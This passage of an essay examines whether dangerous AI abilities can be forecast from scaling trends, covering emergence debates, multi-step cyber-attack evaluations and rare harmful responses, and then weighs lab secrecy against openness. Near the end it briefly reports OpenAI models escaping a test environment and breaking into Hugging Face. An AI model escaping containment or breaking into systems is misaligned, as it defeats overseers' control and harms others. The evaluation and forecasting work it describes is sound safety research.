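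"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that produced many of the claimed sudden jumps in ability. More than 92 percent of those jumps appeared under two scores. One requires the answer to match a target text exactly, and the other gives a point only if the option the model rates most likely is the right one. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when the team instead scored the probability the model gave to the right option. The team also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

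Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found it improving in small models whose scores were still flat. The two groups therefore agree on more of the facts than their papers' titles suggest. But Wei and colleagues thought that a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on many classification tasks, where the model only has to choose among given answers. They also could not use the loss to predict the scale at which a jump would come, and a smooth loss curve is only useful to a forecaster who knows where on it the task becomes possible.

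Some jumps also seem to remain when researchers change how they score the model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. That disproves the claim that every jump comes from the score, but the problem is artificial, and it is unclear how many useful or dangerous abilities depend on depth in this way. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that more gradual scores smooth out some jumps and leave others. For example, if researchers train the same model from different random starting points, the results can fall into two clusters, runs that learned the task and runs that didn't. The average over many runs then rises gradually, but a developer who can afford to train the largest model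 only once cannot tell from that average which result to expect.

### When every step has to succeed

In an article on the mirage paper, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. A simpler reply is consistent with everything that Schaeffer and colleagues found. A harsh score is a bad way to study how a model learns, but it's the right way to measure the danger for many harms. Someone who completes nine of the ten steps in a network attack may still have no access to the data they were after. The right-hand column of the table is therefore closer to the victim's position, and its jump from 11 to 90 percent is real even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

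Longer tasks make the jump steeper. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a network. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right 90 percent of the time would complete the attack in about 3 percent of attempts. The completion rate would be 19 percent at 95 percent accuracy per step, and 72 percent at 99 percent accuracy.

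Real attacks don't follow this formula closely, because an attacker can often try again. Suppose that each of ten steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, and that the model notices a failure and gets one more try. Each step then succeeds 96 percent of the time and the whole task 66 percent of the time, up from 11 percent, even though the model is no better at the individual steps. But a failed step may set off an alarm and end the attempt, and defenders can add more steps. Retries and defenses both make it harder to infer the danger from an average score, which may understate or overstate it.

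Partial credit gives evaluators some warning, because they can watch a model go from completing 20 of 32 steps to 25 to 30, long before it finishes the task. But to predict how often it will complete all 32, they need a very precise estimate of its reliability per step. A forecaster who expects 97 percent reliability per step predicts success in 38 percent of attempts, but if the true figure is 99 percent, the model will succeed in 72 percent.

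Repeating the test until a rare success turns up is expensive. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), one attempt at the institute's simulated attacks costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 for a leading model. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 60 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. A hundred attempts would cost $300,000 to $500,000.

### What forecasters can do

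Forecasts are most accurate for general measures of performance. Bowman recounts that in 2023 OpenAI accurately predicted a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance by fitting a trend to small models that together had used about 0.1 percent of the resources used for the final model. This is still the standard example of how scaling laws help developers.

Even forecasting loss takes care. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on a model with 268 million. The results depended most on how thoroughly they had searched for good training settings, such as the size of the adjustments that the network makes as it learns. With 4 combinations of settings per model size they saw no law, and with 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably. A law was visible with 64 combinations and became accurate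 with 256. Small models were especially sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best possible loss rose from 8 percent at 4 million parameters to 28 percent at 134 million. The team also warns that small errors build up when anyone extends the line to larger models, so a forecast of an ability that starts from a forecast of loss already contains some error.

Predicting ability from loss is much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Scores on 18 of them (39 percent) scaled predictably, closely following a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, followed no trend or were too noisy to show one.

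The 39 percent counts close fits to existing results, but later papers cite it as the share of scaling laws that work, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the share that extrapolate reliably. A curve can fit old results well and still miss the next one. Test scores that jump suddenly may also follow a predictable S-shaped curve that the straight line can't capture. Forecasts could therefore fail more or less often than the figure suggests.

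The trends also change easily, which is more worrying for a forecaster. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tests that two research groups had both used, and three showed different trends in the two studies. On a test of common sense, one group's scores went up and down as loss fell, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different network designs and presented the questions differently, and one had offered fewer answer choices. The text used to measure loss mattered too. Switching from ordinary web pages to computer code reversed which of two training collections gave better results on a reading test.

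In Patel's own results, general loss predicted hard reasoning only weakly. The team ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, by their loss on web text and compared this ranking with the models' scores on six difficult tests in mathematics, science and programming. The correlation between the rankings was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The models came from different families, which makes this a harder test than comparing sizes within one family, where loss usually predicts better. Patel and colleagues then had each model read expert solutions and measured how well it predicted each token. A combination of such measures raised the correlation to 0.81 on tests that the team had not used to choose the combination.

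So the information that a forecaster needs may exist in small models even when their scores are near zero. Several papers from 2026 try to extract it. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to predict, from the first 20 percent of a training run, how a model's scores will develop over the rest. The network uses the model's probabilities for individual tokens rather than the average loss. Across 66 tests its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for standard curves, even though the team had given those curves the true future loss. It also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters from families it was not trained on. But a developer can use it only after the large run is under way and a fair amount of the money has been spent.

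Van Adrichem and colleagues do forecast larger models from smaller ones. They make a test easier in small steps until even weak models can pass part of it. One way is to show the model the beginning of a correct solution, and another is to show the solution with some of the words hidden. They call the amount of help the hint level, H, and let C stand for the logarithm of training compute. Leaving out the terms for a floor and a ceiling, their formula is

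accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the three β values come from the fit. More help and more compute do the same thing in this formula, so a small model with a large hint stands in for a large model with none. The researchers fit the curve to small models at every hint level, then set H to zero and read off the score of a larger model.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the score of one trained with 10²³, a thousand times more. They mixed each small model's predictions with those of a stronger model that could see the solution. The large model got 25.9 percent of the problems right, and the forecast was within 3 points of that. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and tests they tried, including competition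 maths and a very hard exam, ordinary curves had a median error of 21 points, and one predicted a score near 100 percent for a model that got 12 percent. The mixing method cut the median error to 4.3 points.

This is probably the best evidence against a strong version of Ganguli's claim, because it shows that some abilities that look absent in small models leave traces that predict how larger models will perform. But the forecast on school maths depended on training each small model several times. With only one run per size, the average error tripled, from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also requires a worked solution to every problem. That may be possible for a simulated network attack, whose designers know a route through it, and Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest showing a model the first part of a successful attempt. It's much harder for an attack that nobody has yet devised. They haven't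 tried the method on dangerous tasks, and it can't find an ability for which nobody has written a test.

Another kind of forecast has had some success with dangerous behaviour itself. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a company tests a model on perhaps a thousand requests and then releases it to people who make billions. (This is Erik Jones of Anthropic, not Andy Jones, who wrote the overhang post.) A request that the model almost always refuses may still have a tiny chance of getting a harmful answer. If that chance is one in 100,000 for each request, and users make 100,000 such requests, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent.

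The team measured these chances for requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Most of the risk comes from a few unusually effective requests, so they took the ten highest values in a small sample and extended the pattern among them to a larger one. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, including samples as small as 100, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

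Jones and colleagues predict what one finished model will do when more people use it, not what a larger model will be able to do. A developer could therefore use their method to decide whether to release a model, but not whether to train the next one. The method also assumes that later requests will resemble those in the sample, and a determined attacker will try to send requests that don't.

### The record in 2026

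Ganguli's pattern showed up clearly in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. According to Epoch AI, the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, so extending the trend line would have given a good forecast.

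Nobody could have done the same with ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve easily. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it reported a best score of 0.5 percent for leading models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in early September, less than six months after the release. At its usual pace, the index would have risen by 6 or 7 points over that period.

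The contrast is a little unfair, because an average over many tests will always look smoother than one of them, and researchers like to publish tests that current models fail. But Ganguli and colleagues described this same contrast, and it matters here because dangerous abilities are specific ones. Even when an index rises steadily, the score on a particular skill could be about to jump from near zero to most of the maximum within two releases.

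Compute alone does not explain these gains. Both series run over calendar time, and developers were changing their training methods as well as their budgets, for example by using more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The software around a model also affects its score. With no additional training, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent on the same day with another version, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working text.

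Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, offer a way to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Using results for thousands of models on six tests, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed at each level of initial training compute. Then they checked whether that line still held for models released later. It did on four of the tests, which cover skills such as specialist knowledge and general reasoning. On those tests, the share of later models that fell below the line was within 2 percentage points of the expected 98 percent. On hard mathematics the line kept moving up, so models with the same initial compute were getting better scores as methods improved. None of the six tests measures a dangerous ability, but if dangerous abilities behave like mathematics, a forecast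 based on compute will be out of date fairly soon.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete unaided. It had estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models then exceeded both trends. Tasks grow 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one, a large difference for anyone who has to prepare. Unlike three-digit addition, which seemed to appear without warning, this dangerous ability grew measurably, and a forecaster with the institute's data would have expected it to grow quickly. But the forecaster would still have underestimated it twice, and the institute could correct the trend only after developers had trained the models that exceeded it.

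## The case for keeping scaling results quiet

If nobody can say in advance which dangerous abilities a larger model will have, it matters how many developers try to build one. Some researchers wish OpenAI had kept its scaling results to itself. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, including Connor Leahy, a programmer who worries about AI systems that match or exceed people. Leahy said that most researchers had thought scaling was silly before GPT-3, and that this had usefully slowed progress. He called OpenAI's decision to publish "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". In his view, 99.9 percent of the damage came from the paper rather than the model.

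At the time, Leahy was helping to lead EleutherAI, a loose collective that was trying to build a copy of GPT-3 and give it away. This could be consistent with wanting scaling results kept quiet. If publishing the paper did nearly all the damage, a free copy of the model would add little, and it would let researchers without much money study how such models work.

### From a gamble to a budget line

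The argument starts from the claim that published scaling results make expensive training runs easier to justify. Suppose a run costs $100 million and is worthless if scaling fails. An executive who gives scaling a one-in-five chance needs a payoff of $500 million to break even on average. If a published curve raises that chance to nine in ten, about $111 million is enough. Only the executive's confidence has changed, but many more projects are now worth approving. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, an essay that is otherwise sceptical about the dangers of scaling, accepts this step. OpenAI's clear account, according to the essay, gave researchers a justification for spending more on compute, and many people in AI safety rightly worried about an arms race.

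Rivals can also come to believe in a scaling curve just by reading a published result, whereas Hoffmann's team had to train over 400 models to fit theirs. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a laboratory can publish a private finding later, but can't make its rivals forget one it has already published. This favours waiting when the consequences are very uncertain. The argument is weaker when several laboratories are close to the same finding, because any of them could publish it.

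When more people believe in scaling, more groups try to build advanced AI. Wasil and colleagues argue that even if 90 percent of these groups are careful, the careless 10 percent may be the most likely to scale up and deploy powerful models. If each group independently has a 10 percent chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless rises from 27 percent with three groups to 88 percent with twenty. Real groups aren't independent, and having more competitors probably makes each one less careful. Wasil and colleagues imagine twenty laboratories all within three months of the leader, where even the careful ones feel they must cut back on safety to keep up, which puts more pressure on the rest.

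The last step in the argument is that publishing scaling results may speed up dangerous models more than it speeds up safety work. If dangerous models are 12 years away and researchers need 10 years to learn how to control them, there are two years to spare. A paper that brings the models forward by three years and the safety work forward by one uses up that margin. The argument depends on the difference between these two effects, and nobody has measured either of them well, though Ben Cottier has estimated how far GPT-3's publication sped up other developers. Publishing could even delay dangerous models. The essay on GPT-N mentions the possibility that money spent on scaling would otherwise have gone to more dangerous approaches, such as reverse-engineering the brain, and puts the chance that the current type of model has delayed human-level AI at perhaps 20 percent.

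### An idea rather than a recipe

Bostrom distinguishes several ways true information can do harm, and three matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, and an idea hazard comes from a general idea. The idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes a demonstration that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. Because a person could try countless things, singling out a promising one shortens the search.

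The exponents in a scaling law are data, and developers built much better models even while following Kaplan's mistaken ones. They needed the general idea, which fits into one sentence, and a reason to choose it over the other research programmes of 2020, such as DeepMind's plan to reproduce the brain piece by piece. So a secrecy policy that protects only the technical details would miss most of the hazard.

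People at OpenAI thought about this before they published. One of Shevlane's interviewees, whom he calls Cameron, said that GPT-3 had existed long before its paper came out, and that the team had held the paper back because of such worries. The delay lasted only months, and it was tense because another group might have published first. OpenAI delayed its papers on scaling laws as well. The GPT-3 team also set out to write "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis, that gave little prominence to examples of the model's writing. They did not publish a blog post. This tactic addresses what Bostrom calls an evocation hazard, in which a vivid presentation has effects that a dry account of the same facts would not.

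Then, in June 2020, OpenAI opened an API, a service that let outside programmers send text to GPT-3 and receive its replies. Early users posted these replies online. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July, nearly two months after the paper. Shevlane found that tweets about it rose from almost none on 12 July to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The most popular ones showed the model writing working software. The API had begun as an internal research tool, and OpenAI turned it into a product partly to earn money and to please Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion. The company was therefore advertising a model that some of its own staff had tried to play down.

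This is hard to reconcile with Leahy's claim that the paper did 99.9 percent of the damage, since most of the public heard about GPT-3 because of the API. But searches and tweets don't measure what laboratories spend, and the people who run them could read the paper in May. In a 2022 comment under Andy Jones's post about an overhang, Gwern thought DeepMind had turned to scaling fairly quickly, based on when it had apparently started work on Gopher. The two hazards may have reached different people, with the idea persuading specialists and the attention later persuading those who control the money.

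The same comment section shows how hard it is to discuss an attention hazard without adding to it. In a 2020 comment there, Gwern praised OpenAI's bet and wrote that its rivals lacked only the courage to copy it. One reader promised to share the comment on Reddit and Hacker News. Another asked whether that was wise, saying that OpenAI was more altruistic than most AI groups and that the comment was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them". Jones replied that technology executives could easily think of this on their own, and that the API had given them much stronger evidence.

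A moderator who had worried about the same thing promoted the post anyway, reasoning that open discussion would help people coordinate, that many machine-learning researchers already held the view, and that the post had already spread on Hacker News. The last reason is the weakest. Bostrom argues that a public idea can become more dangerous as more people talk about it, and the strictest advocates of silence see no reason to spread an idea further just because it has already mostly spread. They don't think adding a warning helps either, because people who hear an idea called dangerously powerful learn that it is powerful.

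A laboratory that suddenly stops publishing on a subject gives its rivals a hint about where to look. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### What a laboratory can withhold

A laboratory can withhold the trained model, the training method, the result (what the model can do), or the fact that a result exists. These choices have very different effects on what a rival learns, though people often discuss them as a single choice between openness and secrecy.

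| Case | Held back | Made public | What a rival could still learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 2019 | The larger versions, for some months | The method, the results and a small version | That larger versions do better |
| GPT-3, 2020 | The model; also the paper, for some months | The method and the results | That scale brings new abilities |
| The first Claude, 2022 | The model, until rivals had narrowed the gap | Less than a launch would have shown | Less than from a launch |
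| GPT-4, 2023 | The method | The results, and paid access to the model | That scaling still works, and predictably |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Full access to its hacking functions | How capable it is at hacking | That a model can reach this level |
| OpenAI's mathematics, 2026 | The model | The proofs | That a model can produce them |
| Conjecture's secret projects | All four | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone leaks |

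OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so it could watch for misuse of the smaller versions before releasing the larger ones. Within four to seven months, other people had built and released their own copies. GPT-3 was much harder to copy. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained it, nobody had released a full-sized copy, and EleutherAI's best attempt had 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth as many as GPT-3. Shevlane attributes this to the cost of the hardware and the skill needed to run so many chips together.

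Unlike a download, an API also lets a company watch how customers use its model and cut them off, but the company can't do this with an idea. By the same month, DeepMind, Microsoft working with Nvidia, and companies in Canada, Israel, China and South Korea had all trained models like GPT-3. OpenAI had protected its model very well but had done nothing to protect its discovery. Shevlane writes that critics could compare the API to a drunk man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that's where he can see.

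In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, data, compute and training method, citing both competition and safety. But it did publicise that it had successfully forecast some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. That was probably more useful than the parameter count to a rival deciding whether to pay for a training run of that size.

Hiding methods is still worth something when the method saves a lot of money. The best example is the Chinchilla paper, whose recipe for a cheaper balance of model size and data mattered as well as the idea. Wasil and colleagues think the paper may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

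The 2026 cases resemble GPT-4 more than the first Claude. OpenAI's limits on Astra keep some would-be attackers from using its hacking functions, but they don't keep competitors from learning that such functions are achievable. The mathematical results are an even clearer case. Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Axios, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of problems, and that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Both companies withheld their models but announced the results, and under Bostrom's definition the demonstration alone can create the hazard.

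To reduce an idea hazard, a laboratory has to hide the result or its existence. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* of Conjecture, an AI safety company that Leahy runs, is meant to do this. It covers code, techniques and theories that would make training faster. It also forbids employees to let outsiders know that Conjecture uses a known technique for that purpose, or is even interested in one. Those two rules are meant only to avoid drawing attention to the technique, since anyone can read about it. Each secret project has a written list of the people who may know about it, and nobody else should learn what it is about. Employees don't have to deny that they are keeping secrets. If asked, they should say that they are following a policy and explain why.

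### Safety motives and commercial ones

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company generally doesn't publish research that makes AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Holding Claude back probably put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT won the public's attention in November 2022, so the decision is decent evidence that the company's motive was sincere.

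But the same post also makes a good case for scaling. In it, Anthropic says that more computation makes AI more capable in a predictable way, and that training the best models still costs far less than the Hubble telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, which leaves plenty of room to grow. It adds that several of its founders developed the scaling laws and led the work on GPT-3. Anthropic could hardly explain its worries without repeating the idea that scaling works, so although it kept its methods private, it spread the idea that advocates of silence consider most dangerous.

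A company that hides its methods may be protecting the world, its profits or both. Bostrom calls the commercial risk, that another firm obtains your intellectual property, an intellectual property hazard. Both motives are reasons to hide methods, so an observer can infer little about a company's motive from that secrecy. The motives conflict over results. Wasil and colleagues note that sharing findings helps a laboratory attract investment and talented researchers, so there is a commercial reason to announce what a model can do, while the idea hazard is a reason to keep it quiet. Laboratories have mostly hidden their methods and announced their results, as one would expect from companies protecting their business, though this doesn't prove that safety played no part.

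The motives also conflict over outside evaluation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern that the findings might expose trade secrets. An evaluator's report may well contain trade secrets, but it may also contain evidence that a model is dangerous, which regulators and customers need. A company that can veto the release of its secrets can probably also delay the release of that evidence.

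Researchers have career reasons to publish. Shevlane describes a field in which papers at the main conferences bring status, jobs and promotion, and in which everyone expects authors to release their code. Once a paper is out, its authors can ask for a citation but can't control what anyone does with the idea. Another interviewee, Robin, said OpenAI had considered that the scaling papers might make the field more rigorous but might also push companies and governments to buy more compute and race each other. The papers' authors also had a career interest in publishing. Robin found such debates abstract and hard to settle. Wasil and colleagues propose review boards drawn from safety and security teams, a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each publication, and private archives that record the date of a finding. The archives would let researchers prove later that they were first,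 which removes one reason to hurry.

By late 2026, the argument inside the laboratories had moved from withholding papers to withholding whole models. In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), which retells that report, describes a dispute over whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the events of July support that objection. The OpenAI models that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, included one that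 the company had not released.

Bostrom raises another problem for anyone who keeps results quiet while continuing to build. He suggests that military secrets may leak faster as the leader gets further ahead of its rivals, perhaps because nobody can hide much more than one generation of weapons. Rushing ahead would then give the leader no lasting advantage and would only hurry both sides towards more destructive weapons. If AI works the same way, a laboratory that wants its silence to help should also slow down.

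In the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, "Perplexity and Intelligence", calling for industry-wide limits, with progress beyond them depending on how well laboratories understand their models' behaviour. It also gave figures on OpenAI's progress in pretraining, the stage of training that scaling laws describe. Sam Altman presented this openness as part of the effort to reach an agreement. Advocates of secrecy think such figures encourage rivals to compete, but it's hard to see how rivals could agree to limit something that none of them will describe.

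### The cost to safety research

Secrecy also hurts people trying to make AI safe. Wasil and colleagues accept that openness lets outside researchers find flaws and learn when a system is dangerous. Even Conjecture concedes in its policy that 99 percent of ideas aren't solutions and are valuable only because they give other people something to think about.

The strictest advocates of silence reply that safety researchers need to succeed before anyone builds a system they can't control, not as fast as possible, so a publication should be judged by whether it helps them more than it helps the builders. There are many more builders, and they have far more money. They can also use safety research, since a better understanding of how a model works may help them build a stronger one. On this view, safety work also has more steps that must be done in order, so a lost year is harder to make up. These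 advocates accept that the problem will be harder to solve if nobody publishes, but they say that it won't be impossible and that this would still be better than the present situation. They want researchers to share ideas only in private with people they trust, and they admit that nobody has set up a proper way to do so.

The reply works better for scaling laws than for safety research in general. A scaling law is mainly useful to someone planning a larger run, although forecasters of dangerous abilities use it too. But the number of people on each side who read a safety paper doesn't settle which side gains more from it. If a method for detecting when a model lies brings safety work forward by a year and capabilities by a month, safety gains a net 11 months.

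Private sharing would avoid some of the drawbacks, but secrets get harder to keep as more people learn them. Conjecture calculates the odds for a group of 30. If each member has a 99 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. At 95 percent each, it falls to 21 percent, and at 90 percent, to 4 percent. For a community of 1,000 researchers to have a 90 percent chance of keeping a result quiet, each would have to be about 99.99 percent reliable.

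## The case that withholding does little and sharing lowers risk

The forum moderator who promoted Andy Jones's post about an overhang thought doing so would add little to the hazard. He reasoned that the view was already common and the post had already spread, so a few more believers would hardly matter, and most of the new readers would be people who worried about safety. He expected whoever wrote the next post on the subject to say less about the dangers. He also thought open discussion would help people coordinate, because a clear write-up can create common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact and knows that the others know it too.

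The moderator was making two separate claims. The first was that silence changes little, because the people who could act on the information already have it. The second was that openness helps researchers coordinate, and someone could accept the first claim without accepting this one. A researcher who privately fears the next training run has little reason to propose a limit if she thinks her colleagues would laugh at it. If she knows they have all read the same argument and many found it convincing, she may well speak up.

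### Would silence have changed much?

Whether withholding a scaling result would have delayed anything depends on the year. In 2020 the moderator thought belief in scaling was fairly common among researchers, while Leahy remembered most of them thinking it was silly. They may both be right if believers were common on forums but rare among the people who approved budgets, where Gwern and Jones found conviction lacking. In that case, withholding a result might have caused some delay. That seems less likely in 2023, when ChatGPT had an enormous audience and Google was merging its laboratories in response. Google's executives could not have learned much from one more scaling curve.

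Withholding a result also does little if someone else soon makes the same discovery. Baidu had found scaling curves years before OpenAI did. Paul Christiano (2023), an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gives another example in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Within two months of GPT-3's release, he writes, several people independently discovered that the model could write out its reasoning before answering. People at OpenAI had discussed the idea before they trained GPT-3.

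Critics of secrecy add that most sciences advance through small contributions from many people, so no single group is likely to hold the crucial secret. One exception is Claude Shannon's information theory, which apparently surprised nearly everyone in his field. Keeping it secret might have delayed others for years. Scaling laws seem different, because anyone with enough computers can measure them. But rediscovery alone doesn't make an idea influential, since most researchers were not persuaded by Baidu's curves.

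### Who learns from a test result

Christiano wrote his post at the request of ARC Evals, which tested whether language models could do dangerous things on their own and later became METR. The group worked mainly with language-model agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model to plan and carry out a task. He wanted the group to share its tests, the results, and descriptions of what the agents did well and badly. He even favored sharing small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from the results. His list does not include methods for training the underlying models.

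He expects most of the benefit to come from correcting underestimates of AI capabilities. A laboratory that thinks its model is harmless won't spend much on protecting it from theft. He expects evidence about capabilities to be one of the main influences on government policy, unless something dramatic happens first, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. Even a careful developer can fail by underestimating a model, for instance by assuming it cannot tell a test from real use. Clear evidence also makes reckless policies harder to defend. He thinks a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

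Secrecy can catch safety researchers out as well. One commenter said that some people in the field had expected agents like AutoGPT, a popular program of 2023, while many others seemed to have been blindsided. (The commenter still favoured keeping most secrecy policies as they were.)

Christiano weighs these benefits against two drawbacks. People who learn that models are better than they thought may invest more, and researchers who understand a model's weaknesses may fix them faster. He thinks both effects are real but fairly small, partly because the people who push progress along work with language models every day and already have a feel for what they can do. A published test result is much more informative to someone outside the field.

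Extra enthusiasm for scaling also speeds progress less and less. By 2023 many people were already scaling up as fast as they could and were short of compute, money and trained scientists, so anyone newly persuaded to join them would have to compete for the same chips. As a rough illustration, if the speed of progress grew with the square root of effort, 10 percent more effort would add only about 5 percent to the speed. He thinks policy is more sensitive, because governments and laboratories respond to clarity and consensus.

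Progress also depends on so many things, from hardware to commercial demand, that most of them can't have a huge effect. When people express extreme fears that training new researchers or attracting press attention will speed up progress, the effects they claim often seem to him to add up to well over 100 percent of the variation in its pace.

Christiano's "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress. If so, when better understanding cut the risk by 20 percent, faster progress would add back 2 to 4 percent. The guess would have to be wrong by a factor of five to reverse his conclusion, which is quite possible for a wild guess, and he offers no data for it. He had also helped start the project whose publications he was defending, though he says he supported it because he already held this view.

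His reasons fit test results better than they fit scaling laws. One reader summed up the post as a rule that sharing test results is good and sharing techniques for training base models is bad. A scaling law is a bit of both. It describes how well models perform, but Hoffmann's law also shows how to spend a training budget, which most helps people who train large models. The argument that outsiders learn the most is therefore much weaker here. The argument about diminishing enthusiasm does apply, but it applies better now than it would have in 2020, when there were few believers with money.

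### Half a day back

Christiano also argues that speeding up some kinds of progress now slows progress later. In 2023 companies were spending billions on larger models, and he considered what would follow if they were spending only millions on agents. Many cheap improvements would be left undone, and companies would make them all at once when agents became profitable. This would be an overhang like the one Jones described, but in agent design instead of training runs. (Others make a similar claim about pausing AI in general.)

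Suppose that work on agents brings AI progress forward by one day, which costs the world a day of preparation now. Later, when the easy improvements have run out, progress is slower and the world gets c days back. Each later day is worth v days now, because researchers will have more realistic systems to study and governments will be paying more attention. The net gain, counted in present days, is

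cv − 1

Christiano guesses that c is 0.5 and v is about 2, so the trade breaks even (0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0), but he is sympathetic to estimates of c from 0 to 0.9.

| Days returned later (c) | Net gain if a later day is worth 2 | Net gain if a later day is worth 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If v is 2, the result ranges from losing a day to gaining most of a day. He suspects that v is often higher, especially for policy. He would much rather have had one extra day for policy work in 2023 than two a few years earlier. He also expected several more doublings.

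All of these numbers are guesses, and Christiano points out that c can be negative. If everything in AI moved forward by one day, powerful systems would arrive a day earlier, so c must average zero across all kinds of progress. He thinks c is positive where investment has been low, negative where investment has been high, and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of compute.

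This matters for scaling laws because believing one mainly gives companies a reason to buy more compute. If a published curve leads them to build chip factories earlier, c is probably negative and the trade is bad at any value of v. If it only leads them to buy existing chips sooner, they get one quick boost and then have to wait for new factories to be built, so c could be positive.

Commenters raised two other doubts. The first is that working on agents today also teaches people to build better ones, which would speed up later progress and reduce c. The second is that the calculation assumes the next step in AI is safe. If it might not be, the returned half day could come too late to help.

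### How agents turned out

In 2023 Christiano also thought that better agents were good for safety in themselves, because an agent that works in small, readable steps is easier to check than one huge model that does everything internally, and can reach the same level of ability with a weaker model. A critic replied in the comments that developers would soon switch to end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which a model practises whole tasks in a complicated environment and finds its own way to the reward. The critic thought this was among the worst ways to build AI for anyone who wants to check what it is doing. Christiano expected such training to make at most a marginal difference, and offered to bet that written-out reasoning and tool use would matter more and more.

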